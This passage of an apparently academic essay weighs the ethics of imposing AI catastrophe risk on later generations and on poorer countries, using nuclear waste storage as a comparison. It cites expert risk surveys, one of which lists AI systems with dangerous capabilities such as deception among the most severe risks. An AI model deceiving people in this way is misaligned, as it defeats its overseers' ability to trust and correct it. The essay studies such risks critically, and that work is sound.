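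Posiva, the company responsible for Finland's Onkalo repository, plans to leave no sign of it on the surface, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. A German-language study for the Joint Project (2025), by contrast, opposes "burying and forgetting" the most radioactive waste. It recommends a culture of stewardship in which each generation takes responsibility for the waste and the public helps to manage it. This would restore the chain of obligation, but the chain would again depend on every generation doing its part.

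As a compromise, engineers can make it possible to take the waste out again. Later people could then repair a leak, use a better method of disposal, or recycle the fuel. France requires the waste to remain retrievable for at least a century. Kermisch and Depaus favour such arrangements only for a limited time. They point out that being able to retrieve the waste helps only people who know it is there, and the French nuclear safety authority expects that knowledge to last at least 500 years, not hundreds of thousands. Keeping tunnels open also weakens the barriers that protect everyone else and makes the waste easier to steal. Thieves might need only days to remove it from a retrievable repository but several years to remove it from a sealed one.

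These arguments should persuade anyone who thinks people in 2500 have more interest in being safe than in having a choice, but they don't settle how much danger the living should accept to protect later generations. Taebi and Kloosterman (2007) compare using nuclear fuel once with reprocessing it for further use. Reprocessing reduces the long-term radiological risk, but it involves separating plutonium, which increases the dangers to people alive now. A country that takes the interests of later generations seriously might therefore have to accept more risk to its current population.

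### How likely an AI catastrophe is

Engineers can estimate how fast steel corrodes and how water moves through rock. Nobody has comparable measurements for the dangers of advanced AI, so researchers ask experts for their judgements.

One of the largest such exercises is reported by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

In late 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of risk for the following five years, from false information to AI-designed weapons. They did this in three rounds using the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers.

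If governments and companies carried on as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The highest figure among the most severe risks that Saeri and colleagues list was 21.5 per cent, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. With practical safeguards in place, five risks remained above 10 per cent, and all 24 remained above 5 per cent.

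These figures are less alarming than they first appear. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but also a financial loss of more than $100 billion, roughly a thousandth of annual world output. The categories overlap, so the percentages can't be added together. Saeri and colleagues also stress that the numbers summarise beliefs, not measured frequencies. The forecast covers only five years, so it mostly concerns people who are already alive.

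Estimates of the chance of extinction are lower and vary more. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI specialists gave a median estimate of roughly 3 per cent for the chance of AI causing human extinction this century. The tournament's superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, put it at about 0.4 per cent. The tournament preceded most of the recent progress in AI, and a forecaster's record on elections or wars may be a poor guide to their accuracy on an event that can happen only once.

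When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median answer to one question was a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause either human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Theories of reciprocity need to treat these outcomes separately, because extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent later people from existing, whereas a permanent loss of power would leave later people to live with it.

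Even the lower probabilities of extinction matter if the living may gamble as long as the expected value of what they leave is at least what they inherited. A generation that inherited 100 units could then impose a 3 per cent risk of extinction, provided it would leave about 103 units if humanity survived. An economy growing by 1.5 per cent a year would produce that gain in two years.

### What developers promise

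AI developers expect to leave far more than that. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He thought it might eliminate most cancer and double the human lifespan. If he is right, people alive today could leave their children a much larger inheritance than they received.

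The National Academy of Public Administration gives this argument some support, since it counts opportunities as part of what the living owe the future and says research may be as valuable as avoiding risk. Its precautionary principle also allows a dangerous action if there is a compelling need for it.

However, much of what Amodei describes is a gain in speed. If AI achieves in ten years what would otherwise take a hundred, it could save people who would have died waiting. But somebody born in 2150 would probably have had those medicines anyway. She benefits only if AI also leads to things that people would never have discovered without it, or if an early start keeps her generation permanently ahead of where it would have been. The people with the most to gain from haste are alive now, and anyone who claims to be acting for distant descendants should take that into account.

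### If nobody comes after

Read literally, descending reciprocity provides no objection to extinction, because if there is no next generation, nobody receives too little. Gosseries distinguishes the question of whether humanity should endure from that of how to treat later people fairly, given that they will probably exist. His theory addresses only the second question, so counting extinction as an inheritance of zero adds to his rule.

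A defender of chain reciprocity could call a generation that destroys itself the worst free-rider, because it uses everything its predecessors saved and passes on nothing. But a generation whose members all chose not to have children would do the same, and most people would judge it much less harshly, presumably because it wouldn't have killed anyone.

Ascending reciprocity has a stronger basis for AI than for nuclear waste. A waste leak in 2500 can't hurt anyone alive today, but an AI catastrophe might kill the people who caused it, so even selfish people have a reason to be careful, especially if they are young.

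Suppose, again with invented figures, that rushing to build powerful AI carries a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone at once. If it succeeds, new medicines arrive immediately instead of in twenty years. A man of 80 expects to live 8 more years without them and 18 with them. A girl of 10 will have the medicines by the time she is 30 either way, and expects to live another 85 years.

| | Expected years left if people wait | If people rush |
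|---|---|---|
| Man of 80 | 8 | 16.2 |
| Girl of 10 | 85 | 76.5 |

The man doubles his expected remaining life by rushing, and the girl loses more than eight years. She may one day owe his generation support, but that debt doesn't give his generation a right to risk her life. She also has little power to stop the rush, because she is too young to withhold a pension and the man might happily give his up for ten more years of life.

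Theories based on respect explain most directly what is wrong with the gamble, because everyone it would kill has a claim not to die for other people's benefit. These theories are harder to apply to the people who would never be born. Kumar accepts that a risk wrongs nobody in the further future if nobody turns out to be alive then. Hartley's argument likewise protects whoever inherits the citizens' project, and extinction would leave nobody to inherit it.

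Karnein's idea of a shared project explains better than other versions of reciprocity why the loss of later generations matters. If the editors of the long dictionary die at the letter F and nobody can ever finish it, the project's failure is a loss in addition to their deaths. Many people will still feel that this leaves out most of what extinction would destroy, namely the lives themselves. Counting those lives as a loss requires an impersonal view about which futures are better, and such a view doesn't depend on reciprocity.

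### If later people live with the damage

Suppose that humanity survives, but a small group uses AI to set up a tyranny that nobody can overthrow. Saeri and colleagues' definition of a catastrophe includes such outcomes. People born under the tyranny would exist, and could complain about what their ancestors left them.

Descending reciprocity can account for this loss because generational capital includes institutions, but it can also let gains in other capital offset the loss. Suppose a generation inherits 60 units of knowledge and machinery and 40 units of courts, elections and a free press. It leaves 300 units of knowledge and machinery and no free institutions. The total has tripled, so on this view the generation has met its duty.

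This is particularly odd when the new capital consists of inventions. The rule doesn't require a generation to pass them on, so a generation could destroy free institutions and compensate later generations with medicines it had no duty to leave them.

A substitute can sometimes make up for a loss. The National Academy of Public Administration suggests that a generation that uses up fossil fuels should invest in other sources of energy. This is reasonable, since later people need energy and may not mind where it comes from. But a cure for cancer wouldn't make up for the loss of the courts. A sensible rule would require each generation to preserve certain institutions whatever else it leaves, though the reason would be that people need them.

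AI's benefits may also be unavailable when people need compensating for its dangers. If a nuclear waste store leaks, a well-protected fund could still pay the victims. But if AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to take the medicines it had helped develop, and if it led to a tyranny, the rulers could decide who got them. The benefits would go mainly to people in futures where the disaster had not happened.

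The chain of support between young and old could also offer less protection. If machines could produce the food and care that retired people need, the old would no longer need to keep the young on their side, and if the old owned the machines, the young might need them more. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but the possibility is a concern for a theory that relies on mutual dependence.

A theory based on people's needs gives firmer guidance. Ekeli (2004), in *Environmental Risks, Uncertainty and Intergenerational Ethics*, argues that we know little about what later people will want, but can safely assume that they will have the same bodies and physical needs as we do. He considers it normally wrong to impose a risk that threatens their ability to meet those needs, if there is scientific evidence of the danger. The living should then give up the activity, make it safer, or leave later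 people the resources and knowledge to cope. Anyone who knowingly ignores such a risk is reckless, even if no harm follows.

Ekeli allows exceptions when people alive now also have urgent physical needs, because only the living can meet those needs, whereas several generations may be able to help someone in 2500. This gives AI's potential medical benefits for a child who is dying now much more weight than faster economic growth in a rich country. His rule also has a gap, since a tyranny that kept everyone healthy and well fed would not break it. Hartley's respect for future citizens would cover that case, because people without political rights lack equal standing even when their physical needs are met.

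Scientists disagree about AI, so the evidence that Ekeli requires may be in dispute. He considers waiting until they agree, but this may take too long when the harm is irreversible. Preparing for the worst case is safer, but could mean giving up large benefits because of a mistaken fear. He also considers a forum of experts and the people affected, and finds it fair only if somebody represents future generations, who cannot consent. He doesn't claim to know who should represent them, or how that person should choose between generations whose interests conflict.

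### Whether a few firms may take the risk

Under descending reciprocity, a whole generation owes its successors for what it inherited. But a few firms decide when to build the most powerful AI systems. A firm might say that it is helping to meet its generation's obligation by leaving later generations cures and cheap energy.

If five sisters inherit a farm on the understanding that they will leave it to their children, one of them has no right to mortgage it on her own to invest in a promising invention. This is true even if the odds are good and all five together would have been entitled to take the risk. Her share of the duty to pass on the farm doesn't give her control of the whole farm. Similarly, someone who thinks that a generation may gamble for expected value still has to explain why a firm may take that gamble on its own.

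Letting each firm decide for itself also makes a mistake more likely. Suppose five firms consider releasing a dangerous system, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one releases it is 41 per cent. One firm's mistake can undo the restraint of the others, as a few people could in the resource-pool experiments.

Competition may make firms even less careful. Experts in Saeri and colleagues' study rated competition between developers and states as one of the two most severe risks, with a 16.6 per cent chance of catastrophe.

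A man who uses a chatbot to write a letter has not agreed to let its maker risk his grandchildren's lives, and he couldn't agree on their behalf. This weakens the firms' reply that millions of people choose to use their products. Firms can also reply that governments allow them to operate, and an elected government has a better claim than a firm to decide for the living. It can't obtain the consent of later generations either, but it can act as their trustee, which is how the National Academy of Public Administration describes the role of public officials. The Academy's panel also recommends that officials discuss a danger with the people it may affect before they act.

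At least some of these arrangements exist for nuclear waste. The International Atomic Energy Agency's principles call for a national legal framework, and for the generation that benefits to provide the money and technology to manage the waste. According to Saeri and colleagues, efforts to manage AI risks have so far consisted mainly of voluntary measures by leading developers and regulations aimed at them. Their experts judged developers and governments most responsible for reducing the risks, but AI users and the general public most vulnerable to them.

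Making firms pay for the harm they cause, as they would under Fletcher's theory, could bring the two closer together. This would work for moderate harms that appear while the firm still exists. But a firm worth $1 trillion can't pay more than $1 trillion, so it has no more to lose from a disaster that costs $100 trillion than from one that costs $1 trillion.

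## Imposing AI risk on people in other countries

A farmer in Malawi has almost as little influence as someone born in 2500 over when a Californian company builds its next AI system. But she is alive now, so her government could join a treaty, tax the company's sales or side with a rival power. If it can't do any of these things, that may be partly because other people have kept her country out of the bargaining. It would then be unfair for those people to say they owe her nothing because she doesn't reciprocate.

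### Nations and generations

Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1789 that one generation is to another as one independent nation to another. Gosseries (2015), in *Les générations, le fleuve et l’océan*, examines this comparison partly to find where it fails. For example, people can move to another territory but not to a century after their death.

His main example is the St Lawrence river, which flows past Québec City and then Rimouski, so Québec City can pollute Rimouski's water but not the reverse. Generations are in a similar position because earlier ones can harm later ones. However, ships from the sea must pass Rimouski to reach Québec City, and Rimouski could badly damage the city's economy by stopping them. By contrast, people in 2500 can't stop anything that people in 2026 need.

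Some countries without a leading AI developer have leverage like Rimouski's. The Netherlands is home to the leading maker of the machines that print advanced computer chips and could restrict their export, but Malawi has no comparable leverage.

Gosseries uses the river to ask who should decide. He considers the principle that people's say in a decision should be proportional to how much it could affect them. Under this principle, Rimouski might get extra votes or even a veto on water quality, while Québec City would get special protection on shipping. He concludes that later generations should have more power than earlier ones over decisions with lasting effects, although in practice earlier generations decide alone.

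If an AI catastrophe could kill everyone, the principle would give everyone alive a roughly equal vote on whether to risk it. Americans would have about 4 per cent of the votes, matching their share of the world's population. No government is likely to agree to that. Gosseries also admits that the principle is unstable, because who is affected depends partly on who makes the decision. But people in other countries could at least vote, unlike people living in 2500.

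He also worries that giving later generations more power might favour the rich, since later people may be wealthier. But many of the people in other countries who have no say over AI are poor, so giving them more power would often favour the poor instead. Poverty also leaves them with less to fall back on if something goes wrong.

The non-identity problem is also less troublesome here. The farmer already exists, so she can complain that a reckless decision made in 2026 has left her worse off than she would have been without it.

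### How far cooperation reaches

Philosophers disagree about whether people in different countries cooperate closely enough to owe one another a fair share of what they produce. Andrea Sangiovanni argued in 2007 that reciprocity requires equality among people who jointly sustain a state. Heaney (2016) explains in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism* that, for Sangiovanni, people need certain collective goods, such as a working legal system, to make plans and act on them. A rich lawyer has a career only because millions of other people obey the law and pay taxes, so on this view she owes them a fair return.

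Sangiovanni thinks very modest contributions are enough to create duties of equality. These duties arise even in a minimal state, which provides only courts, police and an army, because the rich couldn't keep their wealth unless the poor respected property. Disabled citizens who comply with the law also count as contributors, which partly meets the disability test. But he finds no comparable relationship across borders. The global order depends on states to provide a stable legal system, so he thinks duties to foreigners exist but are weaker.

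Charles Beitz had reached a more demanding conclusion in the 1970s, as he recalls in *Fifty Years of Global Justice* (Beitz, 2019). Rawls held that justice concerns how to divide the advantages of social cooperation. Beitz argued that the world economy is also a system of cooperation, with its own division of labour and rules, so there seemed to be no reason to confine distributive justice to a single state.

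Barry disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) quotes his reply that trade benefits both sides without making them a cooperative enterprise. Prehistoric people traded pottery and weapons, and the spice trade did not unite East and West. Modern trade also has rule-making bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), and Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel argue that countries can't realistically opt out of its rules. They think this creates a duty to take everyone's interests into account, though not a duty of full equality.

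Heaney accepts Sangiovanni's principle but disputes his facts, arguing that some international trade and ownership of capital involve the same kind of reciprocity. The AI industry seems a good example. A company that sells AI services in Kenya relies on Kenyan courts to enforce its contracts and on Kenyan taxpayers to fund the courts. By the standard Sangiovanni applies to the minimal state, those taxpayers have contributed to the company's success.

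Even Beitz's argument leaves some people out. If Atlantis rose from the sea, theorists who base distributive justice on shared institutions, whether they draw its limits narrowly or widely, would say we owed its people no distributive justice because we had never dealt with them. But an AI catastrophe that killed everyone else would kill the Atlanteans too. They would have as strong a complaint about that risk as anyone else, and their complaint couldn't depend on trade.

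The dispute over whether justice applies across borders matters less for the gravest risks. Thomas Nagel takes one of the narrowest views, that justice applies only within states, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he accepts a moral duty to prevent people anywhere from starving or being assaulted or murdered. A government that followed him could hardly disregard foreign deaths, though it might think it owed foreigners no share of the profits from AI. That share matters because the usual defence of exposing them to risk is that they will benefit.

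### A ring of risk

Suppose that country A imposes 2 units of risk on country B, B imposes 2 on C, and C imposes 2 on A. Each country bears as much risk as it imposes, although no two impose risk on each other. If C stops while the others continue, A still imposes 2 units but bears none, and C still bears 2 units but imposes none.

| Country | Full ring: risk imposed | Full ring: risk borne | After C stops: risk imposed | After C stops: risk borne |
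|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Fletcher would call every risk in the full ring nonreciprocal, because he compares the person who imposes a risk with the person who bears it. Hansson's criterion applies to the whole system, so it could allow the ring if each country gained from it and got a fair share. Generations can't form such a ring, because the last one can't endanger the first.

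When C stops imposing risk, the total falls from 6 units to 4. But C now bears a risk and imposes none, while A does the reverse. Although B still bears as much risk as it imposes, this doesn't help C, which did nothing to cause the risk that A imposes on B.

Most companies that build the most advanced AI are in the United States and China. Each country's systems could help someone attack the other's banks or power grid, so each country imposes risk on the other. These systems also endanger Malawi, which poses no similar danger to either country, so Malawi is in C's position. Malawi doesn't fit that position perfectly, because a criminal in any country can misuse an AI system over the internet. But he can do so only because a developer made the system available, and other people in his country can't easily stop him by changing how the developer builds it.

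A catastrophe that killed everyone would follow a different pattern, because the people who create the risk would also bear it. Suppose A and B each create 2 units of risk that fall on all three countries, and C creates none. Everyone then bears 4 units. A or B could halve this by stopping, but C can't reduce it at all, so equal exposure doesn't make the risk reciprocal.

It does give A and B a selfish reason to be careful, but that reason may be too weak. Suppose a safety measure would cost A $10 billion and prevent expected losses of $5 billion in A and $100 billion elsewhere. A government that counted only its own people's losses would refuse to pay for it.

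The risks would be equal again if A and B stopped, or if C built dangerous AI of its own. In the second case, all three countries would endanger one another to the same degree, so the risks would be reciprocal by Fletcher's test, but everyone would be less safe than before. A country that acquires a dangerous system to gain bargaining power might be acting rationally. Reciprocity alone gives it no reason to prefer that the others disarm, so anyone who prefers this must be relying on something else, such as a right not to be endangered.

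### What people in other countries receive

People who bear a risk without imposing one might still get a fair deal if they were repaid in benefits. Chesterman's *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) notes that debates about AI usually focus on how to get the benefits while limiting the risks, and less often on who will get which. The best international figures measure how many people use AI. The first two rows below come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026) and the third from its *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026).

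| Period | Working-age people using AI, Global North | Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the ratio of use in the North to use in the South barely changed, rising from 1.75 to 1.79. Over the whole period, use grew by about 20 per cent in the North and about 18 per cent in the South.

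People in countries that build AI do not always use it more than people elsewhere. In early 2026, 31.3 per cent of working-age Americans used AI, which put the United States 21st in the world. The United Arab Emirates came first with 70.1 per cent. In late 2025, the figure for Norway was 46.4 per cent. Norwegians bear risks that foreign companies create, but they are more likely than Americans to use what those companies make.

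A farmer in Malawi is much less likely to use AI than someone in a richer country. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics they need to use AI, such as electricity, an internet connection and a computer or phone. In some of the least developed countries, fewer than 10 per cent of working-age people use it. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text for AI systems to learn from.

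These figures are a poor measure of how much anyone gains. Microsoft, which sells AI products, estimates use from its own records and counts anyone who used a generative AI product during the period. A nurse who uses one every day to check drug doses counts the same as a teenager who used one once to make a picture. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) adds that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. People who never use AI can also gain from it, for instance through a vaccine it helped to design, or lose their jobs to it.

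Most of the gains that could justify a serious risk haven't arrived anywhere yet. Developers promise cures and rapid growth, and the value of these promises depends on who is likely to benefit. Suppose a new AI system gives everyone a 1 per cent chance of losing 40 years of life, an expected loss of 0.4 years. It also leads to medicines that add two years to the life of anyone who can get them.

| | Chance of getting the medicines | Expected gain | Expected loss | Net result |
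|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a rich country | 90% | 1.8 years | 0.4 years | 1.4 years gained |
| Person in a poor country | 15% | 0.3 years | 0.4 years | 0.1 years lost |

The system's benefits outweigh its risks for one person but not for the other. The total benefits worldwide could still far exceed the total risks, which is why Hansson requires a system of risk-taking to benefit each person it exposes to risk.

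### What they have already contributed

People in other countries have also helped to make AI. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025), a paper on when governments could fund large public payments from AI profits, notes that the value of AI may depend on workers, users, people who supply data, natural resources and public research in many countries. It concludes that the country where a leading company has its headquarters doesn't have the only legitimate claim on the profits.

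A chatbot's developer might pay a woman in Nairobi to help improve the chatbot's answers by rating them, though her wage may be low if she had few other jobs to choose from. The developer might also copy recipes from the website of a man in Laos, who receives nothing and may not know that he contributed.

This makes it hard to treat their contributions as a sign that they accepted the project. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, explain why consent is difficult even for people who are asked. An actor might let a company train a system on recordings of her voice to produce audiobooks, but the same system could later make her seem to endorse a politician. She can't foresee everything it might produce. She also can't easily withdraw her consent, because her recordings have already shaped the system, and removing their influence may require retraining it from scratch.

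Actors in the United States have had some success in setting terms through their union, SAG-AFTRA, which reached agreements with two AI voice companies. The agreements let actors decide whether to take part and give them some control over how their voices are used. Pistilli and Trevelin think it is unclear how much the agreements protect actors. But the actors had a union whose members had voted almost unanimously to authorise a strike. The man in Laos has no such leverage, because no one at the company would notice if he withheld his next recipe.

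He may get something in return when he uses a free chatbot, but a company can't count the same benefit as compensation twice. If the chatbot compensates him for his recipes, it doesn't also compensate him for the risk. Similarly, a landlord who gives a tenant a month's free rent for painting the kitchen can't later claim that the free month was compensation for a dangerous boiler.

His contribution therefore makes exposing him to risk harder to defend, because the developer already owes him something apart from the risk. But his protection should not depend on that contribution, since his neighbour, who has never put anything on the internet, faces the same danger and has just as strong a claim not to be killed.

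### Proposals for sharing the benefits

Several proposals would send more of AI's benefits abroad. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* lists royalties, internationally governed funds, and taxes in the countries where companies make their money, but doesn't favour any of them. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) recommends sharing computing power, algorithms and data with developing countries under controls, and helping them train people and improve their infrastructure.

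Sharing data centres and skills would do more for the farmer than a free chatbot she can't connect to. The controls matter because some of what countries might share is dangerous. If sharing computing power allowed ten more countries to build risky systems, it would spread the benefits but also create ten new sources of risk.

Another reason to share AI resources is to persuade countries to accept safety rules. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing them could encourage countries without leading developers to sign a treaty. It also cites the view of Claire Dennis and colleagues that sharing may appeal to leading countries that want more of the world market. Sharing for that reason could last longer than sharing out of charity, but the leading countries would then choose what to share partly based on what they hoped to sell.

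It also describes a certification scheme in which countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. This would put pressure on reckless governments. For a poor country with no AI industry, the scheme might closely resemble the WTO arrangement that Cohen and Sabel criticise, in which countries are formally free to stay out but would be ruined if they did. A government that signs because it would otherwise lose access to medicines receives a benefit but has little say in the terms.

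Whether poorer countries have a real say depends on who writes the rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* says that technologically advanced countries dominate AI governance and identifies this unequal participation as a problem. It proposes a transparent decision-making procedure modeled on the WTO's dispute settlement system. Clear procedures would help a small country enforce existing rules but would give it little influence over what those rules are.

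Maffettone (2014), in *Reciprocity, Equality and International Justice*, criticises Sangiovanni's limits on equality and argues that we should worry about inequality between countries partly because it shapes international institutions. On this view, the farmer could have a complaint about how AI's profits are distributed even if she had enough to live on, because wealth helps other countries decide what risks she will face.

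People may have no say in the AI risks imposed on them even if their government has a vote. Thomas Pogge has long objected that international law lets any group that controls a country sell its resources and borrow money in its people's name, however the group came to power. A dictator could similarly accept a data centre and a large payment in return for supporting lax safety rules. His people would bear the risk and might receive none of the money. An international body can reduce this problem, but not eliminate it, by hearing from unions, opposition parties and scientists as well as governments.

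### Whether broad access would make the exchange fair

The developers' best defence starts from how cheaply AI can spread. Once a company has trained a system, serving another user costs very little by comparison, so a farmer with a phone can consult much the same system as a surgeon in Boston. The farmer may gain more from it, because she may live a day's journey from the nearest doctor, while the surgeon has colleagues to ask. Her country doesn't have to pay for the research. If access became nearly universal, even a strict follower of Hansson might accept that the system worked to the farmer's advantage and gave her a fair share.

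A defender can add, as Hansson did about driving, that requiring everyone's explicit consent would give each person a veto. If every country had a veto over AI, one government could delay new medicines for eight billion people.

This is a serious argument, and it would be even stronger if the four billion people without the basics had them. But it tends to justify the risks of one system with the benefits of another. The farmer could keep the chatbot she uses today even if its developer never built anything more dangerous. Giving her access to today's AI might make today's risks fair, but it doesn't justify the risks of the next system. To justify those, the developer has to point to what the next system will add, compared with what she would get from existing systems or from slower and more careful work.

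Her use of AI is also weak evidence that she accepts the risk, because she would face it whether or not she used AI. If a company builds a dam that floods the only road out of a village, the villagers will probably take the free ferry it offers. That would be sensible, but it wouldn't mean they had agreed to the flood.

A company or its government could also cut off her access whenever it liked, while the danger would remain. Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being subject to another's arbitrary power, would object even if nobody ever cut her off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with slaves whose owner chooses not to interfere with them, but who are still not free because the owner could change course. The comparison is harsh on a company that offers a useful product, but it shows why generosity doesn't fully replace a right.

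People can have a say in the risks others impose on them without having a veto, so the objection about vetoes is correct but limited. A resident of Stockholm can't ban cars, but she can vote for the politicians who set the speed limit, and she can sue a driver who injures her. An international body could give countries without AI developers votes on safety limits, access to inspectors' findings and a way to claim compensation, without letting any one of them stop all development.

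How much this matters depends on the risk. If AI risked causing some fraud and disruption in Malawi but also gave most people there a good doctor, few of them would have much reason to complain that nobody had consulted them. But if developers take even a small chance of killing everyone, they risk a harm that no later benefit could make up for and that would leave no court to hear a claim. The farmer would then need a say before the developers took the risk, and she could be given one because she is already alive, unlike someone born in 2500.
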